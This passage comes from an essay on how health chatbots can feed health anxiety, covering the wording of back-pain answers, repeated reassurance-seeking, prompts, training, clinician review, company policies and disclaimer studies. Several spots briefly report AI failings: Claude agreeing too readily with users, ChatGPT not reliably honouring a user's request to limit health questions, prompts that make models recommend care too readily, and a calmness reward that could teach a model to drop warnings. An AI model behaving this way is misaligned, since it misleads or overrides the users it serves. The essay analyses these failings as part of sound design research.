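The first line names the likely cause before the rare ones and says how rare those are. Trials of positive framing modestly support this approach. The framing sometimes reduced symptoms for a short time, but the trials did not test giving both numbers together. The line also avoids overstating certainty. "You have strained a muscle" might be more reassuring, as the label "lumbar sprain" was in the experiment with imagined patients, but doctors can seldom identify the cause of back pain that confidently.

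There is better evidence for leaving out the worn discs, at least for its effect on beliefs. In the same experiment, the term "degeneration" made people expect a slower recovery and want more scans than "episode of back pain" did. It is much less clear whether the term makes backs hurt more. If the woman had already had a scan showing worn discs, hiding this would be dishonest, and the chatbot should instead explain how common they are in people without pain.

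The line about movement no longer predicts pain. The best evidence for this change is a trial in which women warned of a "big bee sting" rated an injection as more painful, though that warning came seconds before the needle. The line still mentions that moving may hurt, because someone told only that moving is safe could take the first twinge as a sign of damage. In the Sydney trial, pain education made people less likely to believe that pain is a sign of damage, but it did not reliably reduce their pain.

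"Monitor your symptoms closely" doesn't tell the woman what to look for or when to stop. The new version names two signs and sets a date. This should give her less reason to keep checking, but that is an inference from research on attention and health anxiety, as no trial seems to have compared the two kinds of advice. Clinicians would have to decide which signs to include in a real product. They might want more than two, but a long list could lead her to keep checking again.

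Offering further detail lets the user decide how much to read about tumours. The reason for offering it comes more from the ethics of disclosure than from evidence about symptoms. The chatbot should make the offer only once, because repeating it in every reply could keep an anxious person asking.

This order suits someone with no warning signs. If the woman had mentioned numbness around her groin, the chatbot should first tell her to go to an emergency department and could give the explanation later.

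### When someone keeps asking

A single calm answer won't help much if the person asks again ten minutes later. The clearest sign of a reassurance cycle is a repeated question with no new facts in it. Other signs include asking for certainty ("are you completely sure?"), reporting one measurement after another, and doubting one's own memory. The question about the dog and rabies includes the phrase "I'm not sure if it touched me", which Guo and colleagues call a classic symptom of OCD. None of the three chatbots they tested raised the possibility of anxiety in reply. Across all 21 questions, the chatbots raised it in only 33% to 43% of answers.

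The chatbot should first find out whether anything has changed. If the pain has spread or a new symptom has appeared, the person needs a new answer. If not, it could reply: "You've asked about this three times tonight and nothing has changed, so my answer is the same. Another check would probably help for only a few minutes. The two signs I gave you are still reasons to go to hospital. Would you like help with the worry itself?" This repeats the advice about when to seek care without adding anything to monitor. By contrast, ChatGPT responded to Pan's worry about his blood pressure with new criteria to check.

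Refusing to answer would be simpler, but the person could open another chatbot, and their next question might describe a real emergency. Therapists who treat health anxiety might find even this short reply too reassuring, since they teach patients to go without an answer. But therapists know their patients and see them again, whereas a chatbot may be talking to someone who has never heard of health anxiety. It can also misjudge someone who asks three times because the first two answers were confusing, and who would reasonably resent a suggestion that the problem is worry.

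To recognise a cycle that runs over days or weeks, the chatbot has to remember earlier conversations. Guo and colleagues strongly oppose giving AI companies details of people's mental health. They want chatbots to detect anxiety from the question itself and to avoid alarming any user needlessly. This protects privacy, but a chatbot that forgets every conversation will treat a user's twentieth question about the same mole as if it were the first.

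OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a product that keeps health memories separate from ordinary chats, lets users view and delete them, and does not use health conversations to train the company's main models. These controls reduce the risk of exposure, but a stored note that someone is anxious could still do harm, for example if the chatbot used it to discount new chest pain. People with anxiety already fear that doctors will make this mistake.

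It would be safer for the chatbot to store only what the person asked and when, without a label such as "health anxiety", and only with their agreement. Users could also set the limit themselves. ChatGPT Health accepts instructions to avoid sensitive topics or change how it frames answers, so a user could ask it to point out repeated questions. This would work only if the chatbot complied, and ChatGPT did not do so reliably when the journalist Lazzaro asked it to limit her health questions.

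### Four ways to build it in

The quickest method is to write instructions that the model receives before each conversation. A developer can change these instructions in a day and compare the results, but their effects are hard to predict. When Hua and colleagues told models to be brief, safe and action-oriented, most became more likely to recommend professional care too readily.

A more specific instruction did better in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The instruction was to consider how serious a condition might be separately from how urgently the person needed care. With it, GPT-5.3 Instant chose an acceptable level of care in 90% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 88%, the two highest scores in the study. These figures come from a single run, and the instruction may not have the same effect on other models.

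In *Deficiencies in clinical reasoning of LLMs in low back pain management*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two older models instructions for answering seven back-pain questions that models had answered badly. The instructions were to state all safety precautions, rely on evidence, admit uncertainty and give practical details. DeepSeek-V2.5 improved on all five measures, including safety. GPT-4o improved on the other four but not significantly on safety. Specialists rated the answers, but they did not rate how frightening the answers were. An instruction to state every precaution could easily make an answer safer by these ratings but more alarming to read.

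Instructions also reach only some users. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the instructions for its Claude apps do not apply when other businesses connect to the model directly. A clinic that built a chatbot on Claude would have to write its own instructions.

Training changes the model, so its effects carry over to products that other companies build on it. Anthropic found that Claude agreed too readily with users who wanted relationship advice, and created training examples from such situations. The next model did this half as often when giving relationship advice, and it improved in other areas too. A developer could do the same with pairs of alarming and calm health answers. A model rewarded only for sounding calm could learn to drop warnings, so the reward has to penalise leaving out an emergency sign more heavily than including a frightening sentence.

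A third option is to use a specialised medical model. Guo and colleagues suggest passing health questions to one behind the scenes, because advertising it could tempt people to trust it before it is ready. In *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, Moëll and Sand Aronsson distinguish general chatbots from models tuned and validated for a clinical task, but warn that the latter still make mistakes. More medical knowledge would help a model judge which headaches are dangerous, but it would not necessarily improve the wording, since medical textbooks can be as alarming as any chatbot.

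Clinicians could also review answers. Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health every week, so clinicians can't check each answer before a user sees it, but they can write examples, score samples and look at conversations that a program has flagged. Developers could also give the AI to the clinician instead of the patient. OpenAI describes a study of such an assistant at 15 clinics in Nairobi, covering 39,849 visits, in which diagnostic errors fell by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. The patient then hears the result from someone who can see how they react. But a clinician can be misled too. In a hypothetical case from Moëll and Sand Aronsson, a junior doctor reads that a patient's chest pain is probably muscular or due to anxiety, delays a blood test and misses a heart attack.

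It seems sensible to set the chatbot's tone through instructions first, because a developer can test several versions on users before training the best one into the model. Clinicians would be most useful in deciding which warnings the chatbot must never omit.

### What the companies say they want

One example in OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave, comes close to the rewritten answer. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a user gets dizzy on standing up quickly and asks what is wrong. The approved answer says that this typically results from a brief drop in blood pressure, suggests standing up slowly, and recommends seeing a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. The spec treats a flat diagnosis as a violation. However, the approved answer lists neurological and heart conditions among the common causes without saying how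 common they are, and "sudden" is a poor warning sign for someone who has just said that the dizziness comes on when they stand up.

The same document tells models to avoid "unrealistic reassurances" in conversations about mental health, and never to change the subject or quit. Both rules fit the approach to repeated questions described above. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT Health says doctors helped shape how urgently the product encourages people to see a clinician. OpenAI said its work on sensitive conversations focused on psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. It did not list health anxiety, though someone who asks for reassurance all night may well be relying on the chatbot emotionally.

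Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have, describes the risk of Claude being overly cautious or unhelpful as "just as real" as the risk of it being harmful or dishonest. Anthropic also says it might give Claude extra guidelines on specific subjects, including medical advice. For conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic combines instructions, training and changes to the product. It could use the same combination for health anxiety.

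These documents describe the companies' aims, and their products don't always match them. When a user told ChatGPT-5.5 only that they felt dizzy, it put emergency care ahead of the ordinary causes, though that user had given it less information than the one in the Model Spec, who had mentioned standing up.

Companies also rely on notices such as "AI can make mistakes". In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 500 American adults to test whether fuller notices work better. One group saw only the standard notice. The others first read cards that explained particular risks with examples, and some also learned how LLMs produce such errors. Everyone then read the same five health conversations.

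The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.1 to 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 5 (d = −0.45), and cards specifically about health lowered it further. But on average they did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot (3.9 with the cards and 4.0 without them, a difference that could be due to chance). The cards seem to have helped most the people who already knew more about AI, who did become more confident.

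Zhou and colleagues did not measure anxiety or symptoms, so it is unknown whether such notices increase or reduce nocebo effects. A reader who trusts a chatbot less may take an alarming answer less seriously, which would help, but may also doubt a calm answer or ignore an instruction to go to hospital.
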